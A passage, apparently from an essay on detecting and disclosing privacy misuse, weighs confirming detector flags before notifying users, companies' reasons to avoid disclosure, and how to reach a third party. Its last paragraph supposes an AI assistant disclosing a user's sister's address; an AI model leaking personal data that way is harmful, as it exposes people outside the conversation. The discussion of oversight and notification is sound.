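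A reviewer should usually confirm the misuse before notifying the user. Sending a notice for every flag from the detector described earlier would produce 200 false alarms for nine real cases, and users would soon ignore the notices. When a passport number has gone to an unknown recipient, however, an early warning is worth the risk of a false alarm.

Companies also have reasons not to disclose misuse. Blocki and colleagues list notifications and damage to reputation among a hospital's costs from a privacy violation. The software could therefore send the notice automatically as soon as the reviewer confirms a case, so that nobody at the company has to decide whether to disclose it.

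The sister is harder to notify because she has no account with the assistant. The user may be too embarrassed to tell her, and the company may be able to reach her only by writing to the address its assistant disclosed.
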